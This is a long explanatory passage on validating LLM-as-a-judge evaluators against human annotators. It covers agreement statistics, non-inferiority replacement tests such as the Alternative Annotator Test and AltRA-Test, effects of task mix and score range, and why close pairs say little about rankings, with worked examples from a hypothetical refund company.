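Even a judge that treats every system alike can produce a wrong ranking. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves that such consistency is enough to recover the ranking when there are two possible scores, but not when there are three or more. For example, on a scale from 1 to 3, every answer from system X might deserve a 2, while 55% of system Y's answers deserve a 1 and 45% deserve a 3. X's true average is 2.0 and Y's is 1.9. If a judge gives a 1 to half of the answers that deserve a 2 and makes no other mistakes, X's average drops to 1.5 while Y's stays at 1.9.

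### A weak judge that ranked well

People often cite *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that a judge can rank systems well without agreeing closely with human annotators. In the study, judges marked nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions as correct or incorrect. The task was clear enough that individual annotators matched the majority on 98.5% of answers. The researchers also measured agreement using Scott's pi, which is like kappa but calculates chance agreement from both raters' pooled labels.

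Two of the weaker judges, Mistral 7B and a program that only checked whether the answer contained the reference text, had pi values of 0.66 and 0.64, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4 Turbo. Both still ranked the nine models about as well as GPT-4 Turbo did, with rank correlations of at least 0.98. The text-matching program was much too strict, with scores 10 to 22 points below the human ones, but it was strict with every model and put only one of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order.

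Gemma 2B scored one version of Llama 2 about 17 points too high and another about 16 points too low, so no single correction could fix its scores. Percent agreement was a poor indicator of such errors, since some judges with more than 90% agreement gave scores over 10 points off.

These results are old, and the ranking was fairly easy because the nine models' true scores ranged from 56% to 91.5%. A uniformly strict judge may do much worse at ranking systems only a point or two apart. Judges' rankings can also agree poorly with human rankings on more subjective tasks. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which concerns marketing ideas, found that judges' rankings of models typically had a Spearman correlation of 0.35 or less with those of human panels.

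A team that wants to rank systems should therefore have people label answers from several of them, and check how far the judge's average for each system differs from the annotators' average. Tau alone is a coarse measure when there are few systems. With three systems, a random ranking has a one-in-six chance of matching the annotators' ranking exactly, and with five, each pair in the wrong order lowers tau by 0.2.

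### Which statistic to use

| Verdict | Intended use | Main statistic | Report with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Act on single verdicts | Accuracy and kappa | The four cells |
| Yes or no | Estimate how common something is | Judge's yes rate minus the annotators' | Sensitivity and specificity |
| Yes or no | Compare rates between systems | Balanced accuracy | Sensitivity and specificity for each system |
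| Label with abstention | Send unclear items to a person | Accuracy on answered items | Share of items answered |
| Ordered score | Apply a cut-off | Kappa on pass or fail at that cut-off | The four cells |
| Ordered score | Read the score as it stands | Quadratic-weighted kappa | Mean difference from the annotators |
| Ordered score | Measure agreement among several annotators, with gaps | Krippendorff's alpha | The distance used |
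| Continuous score | Read the score as it stands | Absolute-agreement ICC | Consistency ICC, to reveal an offset |
| Ordered or continuous score | Pick the best answer to a question | Tie-aware pairwise accuracy within each question | The result of always calling a tie |
| Preference | Pick the better of two answers | Agreement with ties counted, using both orders | Share of verdicts that change with the order |
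| Any | Rank systems | Kendall's tau with the human ranking | The judge's bias towards each system |

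## Deciding whether the agreement is high enough

The refund company's judge matches the reference label on 81% of replies, with a kappa of 0.53. Many researchers rate a kappa on a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. The CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/kappa/magnitude* lists the bands: up to 0.20 is "slight" agreement, up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". The judge's agreement is therefore moderate, although the 95% interval for its kappa, 0.33 to 0.72, extends from fair to substantial.

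The label "moderate" does not help the company much in deciding whether the agreement is high enough. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a University of York statistics page, notes that what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment will be used. Kappa also varies with how common each label is, so a judge that is equally accurate on two sets of replies can fall into different bands.

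Fixed thresholds also don't account for how much people agree on the task. Calderon and colleagues had GPT-4o sort pairs of associated words into 16 kinds of relationship. It matched the majority of annotators on 38% of pairs, which was enough to pass their test of whether a model can replace an annotator. On MT-Bench, it matched the majority on 68% of items but failed the test, probably because two annotators agreed on 66% of the MT-Bench items, compared with 33% of the word pairs.

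Even a perfect judge disagrees with people who make mistakes. Suppose again that three annotators are each independently right on 80% of yes-or-no items. A judge that is always right would match their majority on only about 90% of items, so a company that insisted on 95% would reject it. The judge would still agree with each annotator more often than the annotators agree with one another. Human-human agreement is therefore a benchmark that a judge can exceed, although people often call it a ceiling.

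### Comparing like with like

Suppose the refund company's three annotators agree with one another on 82% of replies, averaged over the three pairs, but the judge agrees with single annotators on only 78%. These two figures are comparable because both measure agreement with one person. The judge's 81% measures its agreement with the majority of three annotators, which is easier to match.

The opposite mistake makes the judge look worse than it is. The annotators agree with the majority label on 91% of replies and the judge on 81%, but each annotator's own vote helped decide the majority, which raises the annotators' agreement with it.

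A fair comparison leaves out one annotator at a time, and measures how well that person and the judge each agree with the remaining people:

| Left-out annotator | Annotator's agreement with the other two | Judge's agreement with the same two |
|---|---|---|
| First | 82% | 78% |
| Second | 83% | 77% |
| Third | 81% | 79% |

The judge is about four points worse than a typical annotator. (The human-likeness score in *Judge's Verdict* also compares like with like, since it uses the judge's average kappa with individual annotators.)

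The error from an unfair comparison grows with the number of people in the consensus. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026), 16 managers scored ten AI-written business decisions from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the same decisions. The judge's Spearman correlation with the managers' mean scores was 0.715, while the average correlation between two managers was 0.158. The paper compares these two figures directly and concludes that the judge follows expert opinion more consistently than the experts follow one another.

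Each manager's score reflects a shared opinion plus individual noise. A correlation between two managers suffers from the noise of both, but a mean of 16 scores contains very little noise. If all the managers correlate with one another equally and their scores vary equally, the effect of averaging is:

correlation with the mean of k people = correlation with one person × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

Here ρ is the correlation between two people. With 16 people and ρ = 0.158, averaging multiplies a correlation by 2.18. This gives rough estimates of the two figures that the paper leaves out:

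| | With one manager | With the mean of the managers |
|---|---|---|
| A manager | 0.16 | about 0.34 (mean of the other 15) |
| The judge | about 0.33 | 0.72 (mean of all 16) |

Within either column, the judge's correlation is about twice a manager's, so it probably ordered the decisions better than a typical manager. The paper's own comparison makes the ratio look like 4.5, and it could also make a bad judge look good. A judge that correlated at only 0.10 with each manager would be worse than the managers, yet it would reach 0.22 against their mean and still appear to beat their 0.158.

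The correlation also doesn't measure how strict the judge is. The judge's average score was 3.53, compared with 4.58 for the managers. 57.5% of the judge's scores fell within one point of the managers' mean, which Ozturk Birim and colleagues call acceptable practical agreement. A program giving every decision a 5 would have come within one point at least 60% of the time, because the managers' scores were so high.

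### The Alternative Annotator Test

The company's judge was four points worse than a typical annotator on 100 replies, which could be partly luck. It may also be a loss that the company would accept, since the judge is much cheaper. The Alternative Annotator Test, which Calderon and colleagues developed, takes both into account. It is a non-inferiority test, which means that the judge doesn't have to be better than people, but the data must show that it is not worse by more than a chosen margin. It needs at least three annotators, and works like this:

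1. Leave out one annotator.
2. On each item, measure how close the judge and the left-out annotator each are to the remaining annotators. For categories, this is the share of them who gave the same label. For numerical scores, it is the typical distance from theirs (the root mean squared error).
3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both.
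4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's share is higher than the annotator's share minus the margin. If it is, the judge wins against that annotator.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

For the first annotator in the refund example, the judge is closer on 6 replies, the annotator is closer on 10, and they tie on 84. The shares are therefore 90% for the judge and 94% for the annotator. Here are the results for all three, with the p-values before correction:

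| Left-out annotator | Judge closer | Annotator closer | Ties | p-value, margin 0.10 | p-value, margin 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 10 | 84 | 0.07 | 0.004 |
| Second | 4 | 10 | 86 | 0.14 | 0.009 |
| Third | 8 | 10 | 82 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

With a margin of 0.15, the judge wins against all three annotators. With a margin of 0.10, it wins against none, because even the p-value of 0.03 is too high after the correction.

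The choice of margin can therefore decide whether a model passes. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled workers and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. They suggest a larger margin for experts because replacing them saves the most money and because they are more reliable. In their experiments, almost every model passed with margins above 0.3, and almost none passed with margins below 0.05. They accept any margin that a researcher can justify, and list the seriousness of mistakes as one consideration. A team should set the margin before it sees the results, since otherwise it can choose one that gives the answer it wants.

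Even a margin of 0.15 is generous for the refund task. The annotators disagree with one another on 18% of replies, and a judge tested on enough items could pass while disagreeing with them on almost 33%. The suggested margins are also widest for expert tasks, such as medical ones, where mistakes may be especially harmful.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, eight of the datasets had at least one model that passed. Results also varied between criteria within the same dataset. On images of skin lesions, all the models that could read images passed on criteria about colour but did poorly on criteria about shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical. The models are old, but the variation is a good reason to test each criterion separately.

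The test can be too easy when one label is very common. In one dataset of summaries, annotators gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B gave similarly lopsided scores and passed the test on this criterion, even though its correlation with human scores across all four criteria was only 0.12. A program that always gave the top score would also tie with a typical annotator on most items, so the pass is weak evidence that Mistral could recognise an inconsistent summary. Calderon and colleagues treat Mistral's result as real alignment that correlation misses, but they also offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight, which is the better choice for a task like this.

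To compare judges, they recommend using each judge's share from step 3, averaged over the annotators. This average is 90% for the refund judge. The number of wins is too coarse, since with three annotators it can only be zero, one, two or three.

### AltRA-Test

The Alternative Annotator Test needs the same people to label many of the same items. Omar and colleagues designed AltRA-Test for datasets where each item has at least three human labels but the labels may come from different people. It asks whether a panel of annotators would agree almost as well if the judge replaced one of them:

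1. Draw items at random with replacement, as many as there are in the dataset.
2. For each item drawn, pick three of its human labels at random.
3. Make a copy of these labels and, on every item, replace one of the three with the judge's label.
4. Compute Krippendorff's alpha, the chance-corrected agreement coefficient, for the all-human labels and for the mixed labels.
5. Subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha, and add the margin.
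6. Repeat this a few hundred times. The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

The margin depends on how much people disagree:

margin = c × (1 − human alpha)

The recommended value of c is 0.1. If human agreement is 0.60, the margin is 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04, so the mixed panel's agreement may fall to 0.56. If human agreement is 0.90, the margin is only 0.01. (For panels larger than three, the margin shrinks in proportion, because one label out of six has about half the effect of one out of three.)

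The judge may disagree with people by more than the panel's margin, because one of the three pairs of labels in each mixed panel is still entirely human. If the judge uses each label about as often as people do, a panel agreement of 0.56 corresponds to 0.60 for the human pair and 0.54 for the two pairs that include the judge. Allowing 10% more disagreement in the panel therefore allows 15% more disagreement between the judge and a person.

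This is still much stricter than a margin of 0.15 in the earlier test. If each of the refund company's annotators says yes to about 70% of replies, their alpha is about 0.57 and the margin is about 0.04. Adding the judge to the panel lowers alpha to about 0.49, so the judge fails. AltRA-Test's margin seems easier to defend here because it grows with human disagreement and doesn't depend on whether the annotators are experts.

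Omar and colleagues chose c = 0.1 using simulations in which they knew the true labels. With 200 items and four possible labels, the test accepted 98% of judges that were more accurate than the simulated people and about 1% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the better judges. On yes-or-no tasks, it accepted only 82% of the better judges even with 200 items. A company with yes-or-no verdicts should therefore plan for more than 200 items to reduce the risk of rejecting a good judge.

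### How often judges pass

The researchers then ran the test on 20 real datasets with 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. Some models could not handle every kind of data, which left 201 pairs of a judge and a dataset. Judges prompted to reason step by step passed in 71 of these pairs, and in 49 of those 71, adding the judge to the panel raised agreement above the human level. When each judge used the prompting technique that worked best for it, the number of passes rose to 95.

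The task mattered more than the model. All 11 text models passed at reading star ratings from restaurant reviews, and none passed at rating how persuasive an argument was. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful model, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. Its results also show that the Landis and Koch bands are of little use for deciding whether agreement is high enough. When it rated prompt quality, the mixed panel reached an alpha of only 0.44, but the model passed because the human panel reached 0.37. The model failed badly at rating how lonely the writer of a text was, even though the mixed panel's alpha of 0.69 would count as "substantial", because the human panel reached 0.90.

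The finding that about 100 items often suffice is based only on the judges that passed with 300 items. These judges typically needed about 110 items to pass. Some of the judges that failed with 300 might have passed with more, so a failure can mean either that the judge is worse than people or that the sample is too small to show otherwise.

Omar and colleagues could check the test against correct answers on one dataset, CIFAR-10H, which has both human labels and correct labels for small photographs. The average annotator was right on 94% of the images. Of 45 combinations of a model and a prompting technique, 9 were at least as accurate as the average annotator, and 8 of those passed the test. None of the other 36 did. This is good evidence that the test works when there is a clear right answer and people usually find it. But the check is less demanding than it looks, because 33 of the 37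 combinations that failed had lowered the panel's agreement from 0.88 to 0.84 or below, far more than the margin allowed. It also can't show how well the test works for matters of taste, where people agree much less.

AltRA-Test and the older Alternative Annotator Test often disagree. Omar and colleagues compared them on 94 pairs of a judge and a dataset, with a margin of 0.1 for the older test, and the results differed on 26. The tests accepted similar numbers of judges overall, but differed sharply on two datasets. For detecting irony, AltRA-Test accepted 9 of 11 judges and the older test accepted none. For the safety of chatbot conversations, AltRA-Test accepted 4 and the older test accepted 9. Human agreement was only 0.20 on both datasets, so there was little shared human opinion to compare the judges with.

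A useless judge can pass AltRA-Test when human agreement is very low, because the margin grows as people disagree more. In simulations, a judge that gave random labels never passed when human agreement was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed 6% to 12% of the time when agreement was between 0.05 and 0.1, and 62% to 92% of the time when agreement was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Below that level, improving the instructions or finding better annotators makes more sense than looking for a better judge.

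Weak annotators can also make a judge look good in the Alternative Annotator Test. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could recruit them on purpose, and ask researchers to report who the annotators were and how well they agreed. If agreement is low, they recommend more items and a margin of 0.1 or less.

### What a judge can get wrong and still pass

Both tests compare the judge with one annotator, but many teams rely on the majority vote of several. A judge that is right 80% of the time is a fair replacement for one of three equally accurate annotators. But if the annotators err independently, replacing all three with the judge would nearly double the number of mistakes.

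A judge can also pass while ignoring a minority of annotators. In simulations where a larger and a smaller group of people held different views, judges that followed the larger group usually passed. Judges that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated, even if they made fewer random errors than people did.

Omar and colleagues looked for this problem in the data on chatbot safety, where 123 people had labelled every conversation. Four models passed when the test drew panels from everyone. The researchers then repeated the test within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma 3 12B passed in all 13, and the other three models narrowly failed among Latinx annotators. With 13 groups, some near misses are likely by chance, so this is weak evidence that the models misjudge what Latinx people consider unsafe. But it shows that passing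 for the whole pool does not guarantee passing for each group. A team that needs the judge to represent particular groups should test each of them, which requires at least three labels per item from every group.

Neither test can detect a mistake that people and the judge share. If the annotators and the judge all overlook a refund deadline in a quoted email, the item counts as perfect agreement, and a judge that finds the deadline is scored as disagreeing. Omar and colleagues simulated people who tended to make the same mistake on an item. Practically all more accurate judges passed when they shared that tendency, but only 91% passed when they did not.

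## How differences in task difficulty distort the comparison

A judge that passes a replacement test on one mix of easy and hard items may fail on a different mix, and another candidate may do better there.

Suppose the refund company sorts its replies into two groups. An easy reply gives the deadline in a plain sentence, or contains nothing that looks like a deadline. In a hard reply, the reader has to work the deadline out from an order date or find it in a quoted email. Here is how often two judges match the reference label in each group, and what that means for two mixes:

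| | Easy replies | Hard replies | Overall, 10% hard | Overall, 40% hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 97% | 60% | 93.3% | 82.2% |
| Judge B | 93% | 75% | 91.2% | 85.8% |

Each overall figure is a judge's average agreement on easy and hard replies, weighted by the number of each. When 10% of replies are hard, judge A's figure is 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 60 = 93.3. A is 4 points better than B on easy replies and 15 points worse on hard ones, so the judges tie when 4(1 − h) = 15h, where h is the share of hard replies. This gives h = 4/19, or about 21%. A is the better choice when the share of hard replies is below this, and B is when it is above.

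### Reweighting to the mix in use

The company can find out whether its share of hard replies is above or below 21% without collecting more reference labels. It draws 200 replies from the log and sorts them into easy and hard, which is quicker than labelling them. If 30 are hard, the share is 15%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 20%, and A looks better. If the log changes later, the company can recalculate both overall figures with new weights.

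The break-even share is an estimate. With 100 labelled replies in each group, A's lead on easy replies has a standard error of about 3 points (less if the judges tend to fail on the same replies). If the true lead is 2 points rather than 4, the break-even share falls to 12%, and B does better overall when 15% of replies are hard.

Comparing figures from different validation sets is risky. A judge that gets 95% of easy items and 70% of hard items right is better on both than a judge that gets 93% and 65% right. But if half of the first judge's items were hard and only a tenth of the second's were, the first would score 82.5% overall and the second 90.2%.

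A weighted average doesn't work for kappa. A team has to multiply the counts in each group by that group's weight, add them into one table, and calculate kappa from that table. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a study of how models invent profiles of their users, shows why the weights matter. Its judge sorted claims into four classes, and the researchers validated 100 claims from each class the judge assigned, so that they could easily compare precision between classes. On this sample, the judge's accuracy was 89.8% and its kappa was 0.86. But if 85% of the judge's verdicts in use fell into one class, the same precision in every class would give a kappa of only about 0.70 (assuming the errors spread evenly over the other classes).

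Sometimes a judge only sees hard items. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a text-matching program checked bibliography entries, settling 94.1% of the fields and leaving the rest to a judge. An annotator relabelled 521 of the judge's fields, and the published counts give 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.67. If the text matching made no mistakes, the whole procedure would agree with the annotator on about 99% of fields. That figure is closer to what a user of the results needs, but the 80% is the right one for choosing the judge.

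The same study found that leaving out one type of field raised kappa from 0.67 to 0.77, and leaving out a second raised it to 0.84. The judge is no better at the higher kappa, but the comparison is useful for diagnosis because the disagreements followed patterns. In one pattern, entries gave a preprint's identifier where the reference gave the published version's. A clearer rule could settle these cases.

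### Why a narrow range of quality lowers correlations

With scores, a validation set can also be hard because its items are too similar. Suppose a judge's score equals the reference score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If s is the standard deviation of the reference scores, the correlation between the two is:

r = s / √(s² + 0.8²)

When replies range from terrible to excellent, the standard deviation of their quality (s) might be 1.2, and the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores (r) is 0.83. If a company tests only replies from its latest assistant, s might be 0.4, and r drops to 0.45 even though the judge's errors are the same size.

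There is a standard correction. If u is the standard deviation in the wider set divided by that in the narrower one, the correlation to expect in the wider set is:

r_wide = r × u / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

With r = 0.45 and u = 3, this gives back 0.83. It assumes that the judge's errors are as large on the untested items as on the tested ones. That may well be false, because terrible replies are often easier to score than mediocre ones. Labelling some of the untested items is therefore safer.

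A sample chosen to widen the range of scores can also make a judge look better. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people rated 300 responses drawn from the bottom, middle and top thirds of the judges' scores. The paper warns that this widened the range and that the agreement figures apply only to those 300 responses. Even so, people's and judges' ratings of how deferential a response was had a correlation of only 0.14.

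The opposite happened in *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), which uses questions from Japan's national school assessment. Human markers gave scores near 25% to the models' open-ended answers in Japanese, and there were only four such questions. The researchers attribute the weak agreement between the judge's scores and the human ones to this narrow range, the small sample, and cases in which the judge gave 0%. A correlation from so few questions is almost no evidence for or against the judge.

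### Three meanings of "difficult"

People call an item difficult for at least three reasons, and a better judge helps with only some of them:

| What makes the item hard | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| People disagree about it | Each annotator gives the same answer again later, but the answers differ between annotators | Clarify the rule, or collect every label that annotators accept |
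| The judge lacks the knowledge to check it | Qualified people agree with one another but not with the judge | Supply a reference answer or source, or try a stronger model |
| Two answers are close in quality | Annotators waver when they see the pair again | Allow ties, or average over many pairs |

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, two independent clinicians agreed on 74% of 50 items (kappa 0.47), but one of them agreed with an author of the paper on 94%, so how hard the items looked depended on whose labels were compared. A judge's agreement with humans can vary just as much. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, includes one in which a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%.

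Low agreement with human annotators can look like a gap in the judge's knowledge, but doesn't prove one. The lowest raw agreement in the review was 66%, for GPT-5.2 deciding whether a link between a phrase and a medical concept was correct, too broad, too narrow or unrelated. Judges in another study confused chronic conditions with newly inferred diagnoses. *CQA-Eval* (2025) cites Jin and colleagues, who found that experts agreed with a model on the correctness of clinical answers 75% of the time, and Szymanski and colleagues, who found much lower agreement in dietetics and mental health. The judge may know less about those fields, or the experts may share fewer standards. Measuring how often the experts agree with each other on the same items would help to separate the two explanations. If the judge lacks knowledge, supplying the answer can help a lot, as it did when GPT-4 graded maths with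 a solution it had already written.

A team can have annotators label some items twice to see whether they consistently disagree with each other or waver in their own judgments. *CQA-Eval* did this to measure how often people agreed with themselves. Twenty or thirty repeated items are enough for a rough idea.

### Why close pairs say little about a ranking

Close pairs are the subject of *Pair Difficulty Matters*, a September 2026 paper that argues against choosing judges by their overall agreement on pairs if the goal is a ranking. The argument uses the Bradley–Terry model, a common way of turning pairwise verdicts into a ranking. Each item has a strength θ, and the probability that item i beats item j depends on the gap between their strengths:

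P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ = θᵢ − θⱼ

The stronger item wins 52.5% of the time if Δ is 0.1 and 95.3% of the time if Δ is 3. The log probabilities of the two outcomes differ by Δ. A verdict for the weaker item is therefore barely surprising when Δ is 0.1, but when Δ is 3 it is strong evidence that the judge made a mistake.

People who vote according to this model also disagree with each other on close pairs. Two of them would agree 50% of the time when Δ is 0.1, and 91% of the time when it is 3. No judge can reliably predict a vote that is nearly random, but an overall agreement rate counts each close pair as much as each pair that is far apart.

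This can affect a ranking. For example, suppose two invented judges each compare all ten pairs of five replies whose true order is known, and each gets 6 of the 10 right. The near-misser reverses the four pairs of replies that are next to each other in the true order. The far-misser gets those four right but reverses four pairs that are further apart (first and third, first and fourth, first and fifth, second and fifth).

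| True position | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins from the near-misser | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Wins from the far-misser | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The evaluator that misjudges pairs of similar quality still recovers the correct order, apart from two ties, while the one that misjudges pairs far apart in quality ranks the best reply last. Each mistake moves one win from the better reply to the worse one, however large the gap between them. But mistakes between neighbours in the ranking mostly cancel, because a reply that loses a win to the one below it gains a win from the one above. Mistakes between distant replies repeatedly take wins from the best ones.

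The paper tests the same idea in a larger simulation. The researchers drew item strengths from a normal distribution and generated human votes from the model. They built judges that all matched exactly 60% of the human votes but differed in where they disagreed. At one extreme, the disagreements were spread evenly over all pairs, and at the other, they all fell on far pairs. The more a judge disagreed on far pairs, the worse its ranking matched the true ranking.

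The size of the gap between the judges depends on the simulation's settings. It grew when the researchers drew strengths from a uniform distribution, which produces more far pairs. It shrank when judges chose at random on close pairs instead of actively disagreeing, and when overall agreement was above 60%. Many judges match well over 60% of votes once ties are excluded, so the simulation probably overstates the problem for a typical choice between good judges.

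### The tests on school texts and essays

The researchers then tested six real judges, two each from the GPT-5.4, Ministral 3 and Gemma 3 families, on two collections of 200 texts. One was CLEAR, excerpts that teachers had compared in pairs for how easily students would understand them. The other was a set of essays from ASAP 2.0 that people had scored from 1 to 6. Each judge compared pairs in both orders. The researchers ranked the texts by each judge's verdicts and correlated that ranking with the human one.

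They checked whether several popular measures of reliability could have predicted which rankings would be accurate. Six judges on two collections give 12 points, over which the Spearman correlations with ranking accuracy were as follows:

| Measure | Correlation | p-value, corrected for five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both orders, widest quarter of gaps | 0.897 | 0.001 |
| Same verdict in both orders, all pairs | 0.559 | 0.20 |
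| Same verdict in both orders, narrowest quarter of gaps | 0.245 | 0.89 |
| Share of inconsistent verdicts that favour the first text | 0.126 | 0.89 |
| Share of triples whose verdicts don't fit one order | −0.608 | 0.17 |

On CLEAR, Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, but their rankings correlated about equally well with the human ranking (0.68 and 0.69). Even on the far pairs, Gemma was consistent only 46% of the time, which was evidently enough to recover most of the ranking. GPT-5.4-mini was about as consistent as nano on CLEAR (80%), but its ranking correlated much better with the human one, at 0.83.

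Twelve points from six judges are not much evidence, since each judge appears twice. But the result doesn't seem to depend on the odd behaviour of Gemma-3-4B. Without that model, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.86 for consistency on far pairs and 0.25 for overall consistency. The correlation for overall consistency was higher on the essays alone, at about 0.83, than on CLEAR, at 0.37. The researchers acknowledge that a moderate correlation can miss significance with so few points, so the table doesn't show that overall consistency is useless.

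The test is also limited to two collections from education, and it uses small judges because larger ones score too close to the maximum on these texts. The essay scores are whole numbers, so 28% of the essay pairs are tied and may hide real differences, although removing those pairs left the 0.897 unchanged. The test measures consistency between orders rather than agreement with people. A judge that always prefers the longer text would be consistent on far pairs and could still be wrong.

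To apply the lesson to a new task, a team must know which pairs of answers are far apart in quality. Human scores for each answer would show this, but most preference data contain only isolated pairs. The researchers suggest ranking the items where possible, but don't recommend a particular measure where it isn't.

### When close pairs do matter

Close pairs matter most when a team ranks systems of nearly equal quality. If Δ between two systems is 0.1, people prefer the better one on 52.5% of questions. A team would need about 3,100 independent votes for an 80% chance of detecting that lead at p < 0.05. Even with that many votes, a judge whose preferences are shifted three percentage points towards the weaker system would reverse the order. *Pair Difficulty Matters* also notes that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and leaderboards fill with similar systems.

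Two systems can be close on average and still give very different answers to individual questions. One may fail a hard question that the other gets right, so even a mediocre judge can pick the better answer. The paper therefore recommends choosing questions on which the systems' answers differ clearly in quality. Making questions harder isn't enough, because if both systems fail, their answers are again close in quality.

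If the refund company wants to know whether a new assistant is clearly better than the old one, it should compare judges mainly on pairs of replies that differ clearly in quality. If it wants to pick the best of several good drafts, nearly all its pairs will be close in quality, and a judge's results on pairs with a clear difference are weak evidence of how well it will do.

### Items that are hard for people and items that are hard for judges

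People and model judges may find different items hard. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that common measures of reliability mix the judge's properties with the sample's quality. Psychologists developed item response theory to make a similar separation in exams, between a student's ability and a question's difficulty. In October 2026, *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* applied a version of it to 1,600 news summaries. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the article, and 17 open-weight models then rated the same summaries.

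The researchers fitted this model to the human ratings, and separately to the models' ratings:

log [P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = quality − rater severity − criterion severity − threshold for c

The fitted model gives an expected score for each rater. The "residual hardness" of a summary on one criterion is the average distance between the raters' actual and expected scores. If three raters have expected scores of 3.5, 4.0 and 4.2 but give 5, 2 and 4, the distances are 1.5, 2.0 and 0.2, and the hardness is about 1.2. A terrible summary is not hard in this sense if every rater gives it the low score expected of them.

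People and model judges agreed moderately on quality, with a Spearman correlation of 0.371, but their hardness scores for single criteria correlated at only 0.089. Weak judges and careless crowd workers don't explain the gap, because it widened when the researchers kept only the three experts and the seven models with at least 7 billion parameters. The correlation for quality rose to 0.688, while the correlation for hardness barely changed, at 0.092.

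They also split the 6,400 combinations of a summary and a criterion at the median hardness for each panel. If hardness for people and hardness for judges were unrelated, 25% of the combinations would be easy for people and hard for judges. The actual share was 23%. The criterion made a large difference:

| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the article | 50.8% | 74.7% |
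| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

The model judges did poorly at checking summaries against their articles, possibly because the task requires care. The human annotators may have applied more varied standards when rating coherence.

The true overlap is probably larger than the measured 0.089. A hardness score based on three or eight ratings is noisy, and noise lowers correlations. Hardness also measures how unpredictable the raters were, not whether they were wrong, so an item on which all 17 models make the same mistake can count as easy. The largest model had only 14 billion parameters, and different items may be hard for frontier judges.

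*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) provides similar evidence, although it concerns treatment decisions rather than grading. Clinicians agreed with one another most on case descriptions written by people and least on summaries, while language models showed the opposite pattern. A team that counts an item as hard only when human votes are split may therefore overlook the items on which its model judge is least reliable.

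### One judge, altered medical concepts

Li and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators on unaltered medical concepts and 0.24 on altered ones. Their account differs from the original study.

In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI*, Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) built simulated patients to test a chatbot that helps choose antidepressants. Two annotators and the judge checked whether each medical fact in a conversation matched the patient's profile. The simulated patients nearly always got their facts right, so anyone could have reached high agreement by marking everything accurate. The researchers therefore replaced 292 of the 1,786 concepts with similar but clinically different ones, such as prehypertension in place of hypertension.

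In the published study, the 0.78 covers all 1,786 concepts, including the altered ones. (The review cites an earlier preprint.) People also found the altered concepts hard:

| | Kappa, all 1,786 | Kappa, 292 altered | F1, all 1,786 | F1, 292 altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two annotators | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Judge with the agreed human label | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

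Much of the fall in kappa, from 0.78 on unaltered concepts to 0.24 on altered ones, comes from the mix of labels. Most altered concepts are inaccurate by design, so one label dominates and chance agreement is high, at about 72%. The published F1 scores imply that the judge matched the human label on roughly 96% of the unaltered concepts and about 78% of the altered ones. The judge is worse at spotting subtle substitutions, but this drop in raw agreement is less alarming than the drop in kappa.

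The annotators agreed with each other on about 76% of the altered concepts, so the judge did about as well as people on them, though it may still not be good enough for a hospital. A team that wants better results on such items needs better human labels to tell whether another judge is an improvement.

Adding altered items was still a good idea, but they made up 16% of the validation concepts, while the judge marked only 1.1% of the concepts in the main results as inaccurate. The overall figure of 0.78 therefore depends on the mix the researchers created, and separate figures for the altered and unaltered concepts are more informative.

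### Circular definitions of difficulty

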